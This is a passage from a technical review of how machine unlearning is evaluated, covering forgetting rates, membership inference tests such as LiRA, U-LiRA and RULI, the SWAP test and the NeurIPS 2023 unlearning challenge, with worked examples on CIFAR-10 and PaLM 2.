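To interpret a forgetting rate, readers need to know whether it counts correct classifications or membership results. If it counts correct classifications, the paper should also say which labels it treats as correct. The raw counts before and after unlearning are more useful than a single percentage, because readers can compute the other scores from them. The paper should also say whether the forget set was a whole class, a random sample or mislabelled data, because retraining affects accuracy very differently in each case.

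A score based on membership results also needs a description of the membership test. *Graph Federated Unlearning for Privacy Preservation* (2026) sets the test's threshold on the original model and keeps it for every later measurement. If researchers fit a new test after unlearning, part of the change in the score may come from the new threshold. The samples used to build the test can affect the score even more. In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025), adding or removing a few of these samples could move four of the five membership scores to any value between 0 and 1.

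The same counts for a retrained model show what a plausible result looks like. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) warns against blindly minimising accuracy on the forget set, and Jia and colleagues write that for unlearning accuracy, "a higher value is not necessarily better". When they retrained the CIFAR-10 model without a random tenth of its images, its MIA-efficacy was only 13.12%.

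## Does a higher forgetting rate mean better unlearning?

A higher forgetting rate is better only up to the score that full retraining would get, because a retrained model never trained on the removed data and has nothing left to forget. In the revised version of their paper, Liu and colleagues compare Forsaken with retraining in eleven settings, and Forsaken scores higher in nine. When they removed 200 random film reviews from a model trained on IMDB, Forsaken scored 94.04% and retraining scored 84.77%.

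Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to generalisation, which can make a retrained network confident about reviews it was never trained on. They describe Forsaken as removing everything the model has learned that relates to the forget set, whether it came from those samples or others.

Their tables support the explanation. If generalisation is the cause, retraining should score lower on in-distribution samples, which resemble the retain set, than on out-of-distribution ones, and it does for all five datasets. Retraining should also score highest on in-distribution samples where the model generalises worst. The CIFAR-100 classifier is right on only about half of its test images, and retraining scores 94.24% on in-distribution samples for that dataset, compared with 83% to 86% for the other four.

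### The score a retrained model should get

The membership test also affects retraining's score. Suppose the test flags a share $r$ of the forget set before removal, and would flag a share $f$ of the same samples if the model had never trained on them. For $n$ samples, $BT = rn$, $BF = (1-r)n$ and, after retraining, $AF = (1-f)n$. The expected forgetting rate is therefore

$$FR = \frac{(1-f)n - (1-r)n}{rn} = 1 - \frac{f}{r}$$

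This is 100% only if the test has no false positives on these samples. Yeom and colleagues define the difference $r - f$ as the test's advantage. If the advantage is zero, retraining has a forgetting rate of zero, even though the data is completely gone.

Liu and colleagues report that one of their CIFAR-10 tests recognised about 88% of training samples ($r = 0.88$). If the test used equal numbers of training and unseen samples, its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 20% of the unseen samples ($f = 0.20$). At these rates, a retrained model is expected to score 77%. A method that scores 60% on this test therefore falls short of retraining, and one that scores 95% is well above it.

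This is only a rough target, because $f$ depends on the forget set as well as on the test. When Liu and colleagues retrained without 200 random CIFAR-10 images, the score was 85.32%, meaning the test still flagged about 12% of them rather than 20%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. For the 200 mislabelled photos, the test flagged only 5.5% after retraining, and the target was 93.45%.

The target can be negative. In one experiment from *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) removed the 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images on which the original model had the highest loss. One of their membership tests flagged 8.2% of these images before removal and 26.5% after full retraining. If the test applied the same rule both times, retraining had a forgetting rate of about −223%. The original model had fitted these images worst, so its outputs on them may already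 have looked like outputs on unseen data.

### Ranking methods by distance from retraining

If the target is the retrained model's score, the best method is the one whose score comes closest to it. The table ranks the methods this way for the mislabelled STL-10 photos that Liu and colleagues added to CIFAR-10. SISA-DP is SISA with noise added for differential privacy.

| Method | Forgetting rate | Distance from retraining, in points | Distance in photos, of 168 |
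|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 93.45% | 0 | 0 |
| SISA-DP | 94.05% | 0.60 | 1 |
| SISA | 91.67% | 1.78 | 3 |
| Forsaken | 97.62% | 4.17 | 7 |
| Summation | 86.91% | 6.54 | 11 |

Forsaken has the highest forgetting rate here but is only third closest to retraining. Across all eleven settings, it has the highest forgetting rate of these four unlearning methods in ten, but it is closest to retraining in only one, CIFAR-100 with TinyImage pictures.

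This ranking also has problems. SISA removes data exactly, so its distance of 1.78 points can't come from leftover influence of the removed photos and must come from chance or from comparing an ensemble with a single network. A method can also come close to the target by accident. When Liu and colleagues removed TinyImage pictures from CIFAR-10, summation came within 1.14 points of retraining, as close as SISA did. Yet after summation, the test no longer recognised about 71% of the retained pictures it had recognised before.

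### Over-forgetting

Going past the target can reveal that the removed data was once used for training. Suppose a test flags 20% of unseen photos, and an operator edits a model until the test flags none of 100 removed photos, giving a forgetting rate of 100%. If the model had never seen those photos, the test should flag about 20 of them, and the chance of it flagging none would be about one in five billion. Anyone who runs the test on the photos can infer that someone altered the model's outputs on them, and therefore that they were once in the training data.

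Golatkar and colleagues called this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photo of her house made the photo famous. According to Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Golatkar's team looked for the effect by plotting the entropy of the model's outputs on the forget set. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its confidence over the classes. After good unlearning, the plot should match the one for a retrained model.

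Liu and colleagues chose Forsaken's targets partly to avoid this danger, but each target is an average. Real unseen samples vary around it, and a model is very confident about some of them. The targets leave out these confident cases, which probably helps explain why Forsaken scores above retraining.

Li and colleagues found much more extreme over-forgetting when they removed 1,000 images of a single CIFAR-10 class. After full retraining, a test based on the model's confidence in the labelled class classified 13.7% of the images as unseen. The test classified 99.3% as unseen after SalUn, which trains the most relevant weights on random labels for the forget set, and 100% after Bad-T, which trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set. If the test's rule stayed the same, the forgetting rates are about 13% for retraining, 99% for SalUn and 100% for Bad-T. The two edited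 models still classified almost all the images correctly, but with far less confidence than a retrained model.

One remedy is to stop earlier. Kurmanji and colleagues developed SCRUB, which trains a model to move away from its original outputs on the forget set while keeping them on the retain set. Because this can raise the error on the forget set too much, they added a step called rewinding. The operator saves a copy of the model after each round of training, then measures the final model's error on held-out samples that resemble the forget set to estimate the error a retrained model would have on the forget set. The operator then restores the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that estimate.

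Rewinding doesn't need a retrained model, but it needs suitable held-out samples, which may not exist for an odd upload such as a skirt labelled as a bird. It also matches only the average error, so a model could make the right number of mistakes on the forget set but on the wrong photos.

When a removal has a different aim, it may be acceptable to go further than retraining would. Triantafillou and colleagues cite researchers who want accuracy on the forget set to be as low as possible, whatever a retrained model would score. That could make sense for content that a model shouldn't handle at all, but it is a poor aim when the purpose is to hide that someone's data was ever in the training set.

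### Scores that measure the distance

The simplest score of this kind is the accuracy gap, the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. The average gap, which the SalUn paper proposed, averages this gap with the gaps on the retain set and test data. If the three gaps are 4, 1 and 1 percentage points, the average gap is 2 points. It is also 2 points if the gap is 6 points on the forget set and zero elsewhere, so the average can hide poor forgetting.

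Another option is to measure the distance between the two models' weights. Li and colleagues found that two methods, SSD and PGU, produced models whose weights were equally far from the retrained model's, to four decimal places. But SSD reduced test accuracy to 82.37%, while PGU kept it at 91.48%.

To avoid retraining, Chundawat and colleagues, who developed Bad-T, proposed a zero-retrain forgetting score that compares the unlearned model with an untrained network with random weights. For each removed sample, the tester computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the two models' confidence vectors. The score is one minus the average divergence, so it is 1 if the unlearned model responds to the forget set as the untrained network does. However, a model retrained without one deer photo still learns a lot about deer from the remaining photos, so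 1 is usually the wrong target. Finding the right target would require retraining a model.

Xiao Liu and Sotirios Tsaftaris (not the Liu who led the work on the forgetting rate) use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance in *Have You Forgotten?* (2020), which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of one model's confidences are below 0.9 but only 40% of another's are, the distance is at least 0.3. They measure the distance between the tested model and a model trained on the removed data, and calibrate it using a third model trained on other data. The removed data counts as forgotten if the tested model is no closer than the third model to the one trained on the removed data.

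All these output scores pool the whole forget set, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If an edit makes the model too confident about half the removed photos and not confident enough about the other half, the average may look right even though every photo stands out.

### The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning challenge

Triantafillou and colleagues avoided this problem in a public contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, by scoring each removed photo separately. The model estimated people's age group from photos of their faces, and entrants had to remove about 2% of its training images. No person had photos in both the forget set and the retain set. The 1,121 teams submitted code without access to the photos or the models, and their code had to run in about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

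The score is based on how easily someone could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Because training is random, the organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. For each removed photo, they recorded every model's confidence in the correct age group and rescaled it. They then tried many simple rules for guessing which kind of model had produced a given value.

Some rules use one threshold, for example "unlearned if the confidence is above 0.9". Others use two thresholds and pick out the values between them. The organisers needed both kinds because the unlearned models' outputs can have the same centre as the retrained models' outputs but be less spread out. One threshold can't separate the two groups well in that case.

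Let $a$ be the share of unlearned models that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, and $b$ the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The rule's success is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}$$

where $\delta$ is a small fixed allowance. The formula comes from differential privacy, where $\varepsilon$ limits how much two distributions can differ. If $\delta$ is negligible and a rule is wrong half the time in both directions, $\hat\varepsilon$ is zero. With error rates of 40% it is about 0.4, and with error rates of 10% it is about 2.2.

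Each photo gets the $\hat\varepsilon$ of the most successful rule, and every additional half unit halves the photo's points. A photo with an $\hat\varepsilon$ of 2.2 gets a sixteenth as many points as one with 0.4. The forgetting quality is the average number of points over all photos. The final score is the forgetting quality multiplied by two ratios, the unlearned model's accuracy relative to the retrained model's on the retain set and on test data. Over-forgetting lowers the score just as under-forgetting does, because both make unlearned and retrained models easier to tell apart.

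Triantafillou and colleagues later compared seven leading entries with existing methods, using 1,024 models of each kind per estimate. Several entries beat the existing methods on both forgetting quality and the final score. But entrants had been able to improve their code using the contest's score, whereas the existing methods were developed with other aims. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers tuned the existing methods on that score too.

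The entry with the best forgetting quality, called Sebastian, reset the 99% of weights with the smallest values and then trained the model further on the retain set. Its score also fell the most when adjusted for accuracy. Some photos remained easy to pick out under all twelve methods, with $\hat\varepsilon$ values near the maximum of about 6, so a good average doesn't mean that everyone's photos were forgotten.

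The accuracy gap was a poor substitute for this score, because several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting quality. The researchers also compared the accuracy of a simple membership test on unlearned and retrained models. The entries ranked differently on this measure, but the results varied too much to support a firm conclusion.

### A test that retraining always passes

In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) took a different approach, based on the games cryptographers use to define security. They divide the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. The operator trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. An adversary receives the unlearned model and a sample from either the forget set or the test set, and has to guess which set the sample came from.

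In the simplest version, the adversary is an ordinary membership test. Its advantage is the difference between the share of the forget set it flags and the share of the test set it flags. Tu and colleagues average this difference over all ways of dividing the data and take the absolute value. They define unlearning quality as one minus the advantage of the best possible adversary. They prove that retraining always has a quality of exactly 1, however biased the membership test is.

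The SWAP test uses only two divisions, because averaging over every possible division would take far too long. The second swaps the forget set and the test set. A retrained model learns only from the retain set, so the swap doesn't affect it. If the membership test wrongly flags a particular photo, the error counts in one direction before the swap and in the other direction after it, so it cancels out.

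Tu and colleagues illustrate this with six samples, A to F. On a retrained model, the membership test estimates their probabilities of being in the forget set as 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and it flags those with at least 0.5. One imperfect unlearning method raises the probability of every forget-set sample by 0.1, and a worse method raises it by 0.2. The table shows the share of the forget set that the test flags minus the share of the test set that it flags.

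| Method | Forget set A, B, C | Forget set D, E, F | Average (SWAP test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Slightly imperfect | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Worse | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When D, E and F are the forget set, all three methods get the same result, so subtracting the retrained model's score would make both imperfect methods look perfect. The forgetting rate has the same weakness because it changes only when a sample crosses the test's threshold. The SWAP test ranks the three methods correctly.

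It can also detect over-forgetting. If a test flags none of the forget set but 20% of the test set, both before and after the swap, the advantage is 0.2 and the quality is at most 0.8.

Tu and colleagues tried several membership tests on CIFAR-10 models after removing a tenth of the training data. Retraining scored 0.993 for quality, close to the theoretical value of 1. SSD scored highest among the approximate methods, at 0.888. But a model that had undergone no unlearning scored 0.587. The researchers attribute this partly to the weakness of existing membership tests, so a high score may only reflect the lack of a stronger test.

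They also proved that a method with a guaranteed small $\varepsilon$ must have high quality. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and a negligible $\delta$, the quality is at least about 0.9. This lower bound falls to zero once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.1. The experiments they present as support for the theorem use values of 50 and above. Quality fell as $\varepsilon$ rose, as they had expected, but the theorem guarantees nothing at those values.

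### Do the scores agree?

Different membership tests often disagree, even about the same model. Li and colleagues evaluated each unlearning method with five versions of a membership test. The table shows results from three of them for the removal of 1,000 images from one CIFAR-10 class. The first treats an image as unseen if the model misclassifies it, the second uses the model's confidence in the labelled class, and the third uses entropy.

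| Model | Test accuracy | Unseen, by correctness | Unseen, by confidence | Unseen, by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.24% | 0% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Retrained | 93.03% | 6.6% | 13.7% | 18.8% |
| PGU | 91.48% | 8.2% | 17.7% | 27.2% |
| SCRUB | 92.85% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| SalUn | 93.13% | 0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| SSD | 82.37% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |

SalUn has the lowest possible score by correctness and nearly the highest by confidence. Ranking the methods in the table by highest score would put SSD first, even though it classified none of the removed images correctly and damaged the rest of the model. PGU is closest to the retrained model on all three tests. The other two versions of the test were useless here because they classified all the images as unseen even before unlearning.

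The results also depend on which images the operator removes. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 images from all ten classes. In the confidence test, 15% of them looked unseen after SalUn, close to the 19% after retraining, so SalUn no longer over-forgot severely. PGU's share fell to 6%. Across the five tests, the share that looked unseen after retraining ranged from 9.9% to 31.4%.

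Li and colleagues take these low numbers as a sign that the tests can't reliably recognise unseen data. That is true, but the retrained model's result is still the right target for each test. They conclude that no metric is a gold standard and recommend using several together. This helps only if researchers compare each score with the retrained model's score on the same metric, because averaging the raw scores would still favour SSD.

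Tu and colleagues also report contradictory results for SSD. It has the highest quality of any approximate method on the SWAP test, but the lowest score on a conventional membership measure, below even the model without unlearning. The two teams' results for SSD are hard to compare because they used different networks and settings, and the SWAP test doesn't measure accuracy.

Li and colleagues also tested four methods from the NeurIPS challenge. After removing images from one class, the methods had test accuracies of 91.57%, 89.33%, 83.40% and 65.60%, compared with 93.03% for retraining. Li and colleagues kept the settings that the entrants had chosen for a different dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried the leading entries on images of handwritten characters. Even after light tuning, only some of the entries did better than existing methods.

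### If retraining is too expensive

Operators use approximate unlearning because retraining is impractical, but computing the score requires retraining many models. The NeurIPS challenge needed 512 retrained models for a small network. The most rigorous version of the score, with 20 independent estimates from 1,024 models each, requires 20,480 retrained models and as many original ones. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that doing this for every removal would defeat the purpose of approximate unlearning.

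A researcher could instead evaluate a method once, on a small model, and operators could then use the method many times. Reusing the same models for several estimates reduces the computation needed, and Triantafillou and colleagues found that it hardly changed the ranking. The exception was the version used in the contest, which needed the least computation. It started every unlearning run from a single original model and underestimated an entry called Fanchuan. Tu and colleagues found that their ranking stayed the same with smaller datasets. But a single evaluation isn't enough, because SalUn matched retraining on one forget set and differed greatly from it on another of the same size.

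An operator can also estimate the target without retraining. If the forget set is a random sample of ordinary data, a retrained model should treat it much like other unseen data. The operator can therefore run the membership test on held-out samples, let $f$ be the share it flags, and compute $1 - f/r$. This doesn't work for mislabelled or foreign images unless the operator has unseen examples of the same kind. The SWAP test needs no retrained model either, but it needs a second original model, trained with the test set in place of the forget set.

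Because retraining is random, a gap between an unlearned model and a single retrained one may be due to chance. Comparing many models of each kind, as the NeurIPS challenge did, addresses this. Researchers who can train only a few can at least report how much the score varies between retrained models. A method whose score falls within that range is indistinguishable from retraining on that test.

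Over ten trials, Liu and colleagues report a variance of 0.34% for retraining's forgetting rate on the mislabelled photos, but they don't state the unit. If this is a spread in percentage points, Forsaken's lead of 4.17 points is far too large to be chance. If it is the variance of a proportion, the standard deviation is almost six points, and the lead could easily be chance. Even so, if each of the eleven settings were a fair coin toss, Forsaken would lead in nine or more only about 3% of the time.

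## How much does the result depend on the membership test?

Liu and colleagues define the forgetting rate for any membership test, so a score of 90% depends on both the model and the test. If the test no longer identifies a removed photo as training data, either the model has forgotten the photo or the test is too weak to detect what remains. Hayes and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly used weak tests and have therefore overestimated how much privacy unlearning provides.

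### Should the test change after unlearning?

Liu and colleagues run the same membership test before and after unlearning. One of the two reasons they give, in an appendix to the earlier version of their paper, is that the test comes from a shadow model, which has no connection to the target model. Unlearning changes only the target model, so they expect the test to work equally well before and after.

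The other reason is that a new test could hide damage. Suppose unlearning makes the model less confident about all its training data. The original test would no longer classify much of the retain set as training data, which would reveal the damage. A test fitted to the altered model would account for the lower confidence and still classify the retain set as training data, so the damage wouldn't show.

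Hidden damage is a real danger, but the original test may not work as well on an unlearned model. It was trained to detect how ordinary training affects a model's outputs, and unlearning may affect them differently. For example, an edit might lower the model's confidence on a removed photo to 0.05, when a retrained model would give it 0.40. The original test would classify the photo as unseen, and the forgetting rate would rise. A test trained on other unlearned models could identify the extreme value as a sign of removal.

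Liu and colleagues sometimes changed the test. When they applied Forsaken at different stages of training, they trained a new test for each stage because the target model had changed. Unlearning also changes the target model, though usually by less.

A fixed test shows whether the model still treats the removed samples like ordinary training data, while a test built from unlearned models shows whether someone can tell removed samples from samples the model never used. Anyone who wants to hide that the data was ever in the training set needs the second kind of test, because an attacker can choose which test to run.

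The choice of membership test matters particularly for Forsaken, which optimises the same outputs that the test uses. Forsaken is therefore likely to score highly even if the removed data has left other traces in the model. A test that uses different information would be more convincing.

### One rule for all photos or one for each

A population test applies one decision rule to every sample. For example, the rule might flag a photo as training data if the model's confidence is above 0.9. A clear photo of a deer in an open field might get 0.98 from a model that never trained on it, and the test would wrongly flag it. A photo of a deer half hidden by trees might typically get 0.27 from models that never trained on it, but 0.85 from the target model. That difference is strong evidence that the target trained on the photo, but the test wouldn't flag it because 0.85 is below the threshold.

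A per-example test has a separate rule for each sample. It compares the model's output for the hidden deer only with what models normally output for that photo.

Hayes and colleagues classify the test from Liu's group, like most tests in the unlearning literature, as a population test. The strongest population test they tried came from Kurmanji and colleagues, and it needs no shadow models. The tester takes half of the forget set and an equal number of unseen samples, and trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the unlearned model's outputs. The result is the classifier's accuracy on the other half. The tester must already know which samples the operator removed, so this is a way to evaluate unlearning rather than a realistic attack.

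### The likelihood-ratio attack

The best-known per-example test is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021. It compares two possibilities, that the training data included the photo and that it didn't. Let $\mathbb{Q}_1$ and $\mathbb{Q}_0$ be the distributions of models that training would produce in these two cases, and let $\theta$ be the target model's weights. Ideally, the test would compute

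$$\frac{P(\theta \mid \mathbb{Q}_1)}{P(\theta \mid \mathbb{Q}_0)}$$

and flag the photo if the ratio is above a threshold. According to a standard result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large network's weights, so LiRA approximates the ratio from the model's confidence:

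1. The tester trains many shadow models, some with the photo in their training data and some without it.
2. The tester records each shadow model's confidence $p$ in the photo's label and rescales it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This spreads out values close to 0 and 1, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.
3. The tester fits a normal (bell-shaped) curve to the values from the models that trained on the photo, and another to the values from the models that didn't.
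4. The tester rescales the target model's confidence in the same way and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Suppose the rescaled values for the hidden deer average 3 with training and −1 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The target's confidence of 0.85 rescales to 1.73. The curve for models that trained on the photo is about 19 times as high at that point, so LiRA classifies the photo as training data. For the clear photo, suppose the averages are 5 with training and 4 without it. The target's confidence of 0.98 rescales to 3.89, where the curve for models without the photo is nearly twice as high, so LiRA classifies it as unseen. The population test reached the opposite result for both photos.

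### Adapting the attack to unlearning

LiRA tests whether a model trained on a photo, but after unlearning, the tester needs to know whether the model trained on the photo and then unlearned it. Hayes and colleagues therefore changed the first group of shadow models and called the result U-LiRA. In each round, the tester trains one model on data that includes the photo and applies the unlearning method to that model, and also trains another model without the photo. After many rounds, the tester fits one curve to the unlearned models' rescaled confidences and another to the retrained models'.

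If $o$ is the target model's rescaled confidence, the estimated probability that it trained on the photo and unlearned it is

$$p = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu,\sigma^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu,\sigma^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the curve for unlearned models and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ the curve for retrained ones. U-LiRA flags the photo if $p$ is above 1/2. If unlearning imitates retraining perfectly, the two curves coincide and $p$ is 1/2 for every photo. The test also detects over-forgetting.

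U-LiRA doesn't fit the forgetting rate's formula well. The formula uses a count taken before unlearning, but half of U-LiRA's shadow models have undergone unlearning, so the test has no clear meaning for the original model. Using LiRA before unlearning and U-LiRA after it would break the rule of keeping one fixed test. Researchers instead report how often the test correctly distinguishes removed samples from unseen ones, which is ideally 50%.

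Even U-LiRA is not the strongest possible test, because it assumes the values follow normal curves. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which the unlearned models' values form two separate peaks with nearly the same overall mean and variance as the retrained models' values. U-LiRA's accuracy on this example was about 58%, but it rose to nearly 80% when they replaced the normal curves with a method that follows the shape of the data. They point out that someone could easily alter a model's outputs to produce this pattern without retraining, so a good result against U-LiRA doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten anything.

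### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose two tests each examine 100 removed photos and 100 unseen ones. A cautious test flags 10 of the removed photos and none of the unseen ones. A careless test flags 55 removed photos and 45 unseen ones. Both are right 55% of the time, but the cautious test identifies ten removed photos with near certainty, while a flag from the careless test is weak evidence because 45 of its 100 flags are wrong.

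The difference grows when most of the candidates were never in the training data, as is likely for a real attacker. With 100 removed photos and 10,000 unseen ones, the careless test would flag about 4,500 unseen photos along with 55 of the removed ones. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate at a low value, such as 1%, and report the true-positive rate at that value.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two unlearning methods, SCRUB and GA+, that look alike by the membership test's overall accuracy but differ at a low false-positive rate. GA+ first raises the loss on the forget set and then trains further on the retain set. On photos that the original model had memorised strongly, the test was right 68.3% of the time after SCRUB and 68.5% after GA+. But at a false-positive rate of 1%,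 it identified 8.5% of the removed photos after SCRUB and 22.8% after GA+. These figures come from a single run and 1% is only a few photos, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### Weak and strong tests on the same models

To compare U-LiRA with the test from Kurmanji and colleagues, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They removed 200 random images of one class from each copy and did this for 40 different forget sets, which produced 10,240 unlearned models for each of seven unlearning methods. They used half of these models as shadow models and half as targets, and discarded runs in which unlearning had failed by the method's own criteria. For every image of the class, U-LiRA had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

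Without unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and the sparsity method from Jia and colleagues, the population test was right less than 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the population test were right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right about 58% to 62% of the time. Unlearning did make the images harder to recognise, but by less than the weaker test suggested.

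This comparison favored the population test, which was trained on outputs from the model it was testing, while U-LiRA relied on other models. The two tests still ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a test that needs little compute may be enough to choose between methods, even if it underestimates the remaining risk.

The effect of unlearning also varies widely between images, which the averages don't show. Hayes and colleagues calculated, before and after unlearning, the probability that each image had been in the training data, averaged over 100 target models. Most methods lowered this probability for most images, but every method raised it for some. A person who asks an operator to remove their photo could therefore make it easier to detect that the photo was in the training data.

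The result also depends partly on chance. For one image that U-LiRA usually recognised with more than 90% confidence, the researchers ran training and unlearning 100 times, changing only the order of the batches. U-LiRA failed to recognise the image in ten of the runs. Testing one model once therefore can't show whether a method reliably protects a particular image.

### Fine-tuning and unlearning PaLM 2

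Hayes and colleagues repeated the comparison on PaLM 2, a large language model from Google. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 examples of their own. These were 100 random strings, 100 questions and answers that revealed invented personal details such as salaries, and 100 false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheese and cardboard. After fine-tuning, the model reproduced the expected answers to all 300 prompts.

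They then removed one group of 100 at a time with two simple methods, raising the loss on the forget set and training further on the retain set. The population test again suggested much more forgetting than U-LiRA did. With further training on the retain set, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at 80% or above for the personal details and false answers, except for a slight dip in some of the final measurements.

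For the random strings, by contrast, two passes of unlearning made the models' losses largely overlap with those of models that had never trained on the strings, and U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply. But with more passes, the unlearned models' losses moved past those of the never-trained models, and by the tenth pass the strings were as easy to recognise as before unlearning. The operator would have had to stop after the right number of passes, which differs between kinds of text and even between individual examples.

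Hayes and colleagues tried to solve this by dropping each string from the unlearning process once its loss exceeded its average loss in models that had never trained on it. The loss on many of the dropped strings kept rising anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

### Do any methods withstand the stronger test?

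In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods across nine combinations of five image datasets and two kinds of network. They tried 300 settings for each method in each combination, then ran the best settings on ten original models with different random starting weights. They ranked the methods by sorting them into best, average and worst groups on each measure and counting how often each method was in the best group. This avoids treating a trivial difference in accuracy as a meaningful difference in rank.

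Two methods from the NeurIPS challenge did consistently well, including against U-LiRA. Both change some of the network's weights and then train on the retain set. Masked Small Gradients resets the weights for which a combined signal from the retain and forget sets is weakest, while Convolution Transpose swaps rows and columns in some of the weight tables. The challenge's top-ranked method was less reliable on other datasets and networks. Further training on the retain set, with no other change, was a dependable baseline, but raising the loss on the forget set alone did poorly.

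Cadet and colleagues used U-LiRA only on methods that had already passed a population test that takes less computation. This is sensible, since a method that fails the population test needs no further testing. But each of their forget sets was a random tenth of the training data, and random samples may be easier to protect than the samples that matter most.

### Forget sets that are harder to hide

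A network memorises some images much more strongly than others. Naderloui and colleagues used LiRA to find 600 CIFAR-10 images that were easy to recognise as training data and 600 that were hard. They then tested four unlearning methods on different mixtures of these images.

Memorised images were usually hardest to hide when the forget set also contained images that the model had barely memorised. After SCRUB removed memorised images alone, the test was right 54.5% of the time. When the forget set included both kinds, the test was right 68.3% of the time on the memorised images and about 50% on the barely memorised ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging causes this, but they haven't tested it. Each unlearning step averages the corrections for a batch of images, so the correction may be too small for an image that the model has memorised strongly.

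They also criticise the comparison that U-LiRA relies on. Unlearning can change a model's outputs on every photo, including photos it never trained on. When U-LiRA examines an unseen photo, it compares the unlearned model's output with outputs from models that never went through unlearning. These outputs may differ simply because of unlearning's side effects, which makes the result harder to interpret.

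An alternative called RULI uses two tests. The privacy test compares models that unlearned a photo with models that never trained on it but unlearned other data. This matches the position of an attacker who has only the unlearned model. The efficacy test compares models that unlearned the photo with models that never trained on it and went through no unlearning, to measure how closely the first group resembles the second.

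The table shows results averaged over ten runs with the researchers' own implementation of U-LiRA. The memorised images were part of a mixed forget set.

| Unlearning method | Images tested | Privacy test | Accuracy | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Random, one class | U-LiRA | 53.75% | 1.13% |
| SCRUB | Random, one class | RULI | 53.32% | 1.7% |
| SCRUB | Strongly memorised | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% |
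| SCRUB | Strongly memorised | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% |
| Sparsity | Random, one class | U-LiRA | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| Sparsity | Random, one class | RULI | 51.73% | 1.37% |
| Sparsity | Strongly memorised | U-LiRA | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Sparsity | Strongly memorised | RULI | 54.4% | 1.4% |

The choice of images made a bigger difference than the choice between U-LiRA and RULI. U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on memorised images after the sparsity method. But both are per-example tests, and a population test was much weaker even on memorised images. Across the four methods on CIFAR-10, RULI's true-positive rate at 1% false positives was on average almost 12 times as high as the population test's.

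The efficacy results show why privacy and efficacy need to be measured separately. After the sparsity method was applied, RULI's privacy test was right only 54.4% of the time on memorised images, but its efficacy test was right 81.1% of the time. An attacker could learn little about which images had been removed, yet the model still behaved quite differently from one that had never trained on them. This doesn't prove that the images still influenced the model, because the efficacy test also detects side effects of the edit.

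### What happens to people who stay

Unlearning can also expose the samples that stay in the training data. Hayes and colleagues found that SCRUB and the sparsity method made more than half of the retained images easier to recognise. For NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, the share was nearly 70%. This probably happens because these methods train further on the retain set and so overfit to it. The catastrophic forgetting rate would not detect this, because it counts only a fall in recognition as harm.

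Other retained images have the opposite problem. Naderloui and colleagues looked at memorised CIFAR-10 images in the retain set. A retrained model classified 96% of them correctly, but the four unlearned models got only 45% to 81% right, even though each was at least 94% accurate on the whole retain set.

Removing data can expose other people even when the operator retrains from scratch. Carlini and colleagues called this the privacy onion effect. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used LiRA to measure how exposed each training sample was, removed the most exposed ones, and measured the rest again. Some samples that had been safe were now exposed, like the next layer of a peeled onion. A photo's risk therefore depends partly on which other photos are in the training data, so a test result can go out of date when other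 people withdraw their photos.

Fu and colleagues report a similar effect across the whole retain set. On CIFAR-10, a population test identified 80% of the retained images as training data before full retraining and 91% or 93% afterwards (two tables in the paper give different figures). These are only true-positive rates, and the test may also have flagged more unseen images after retraining.

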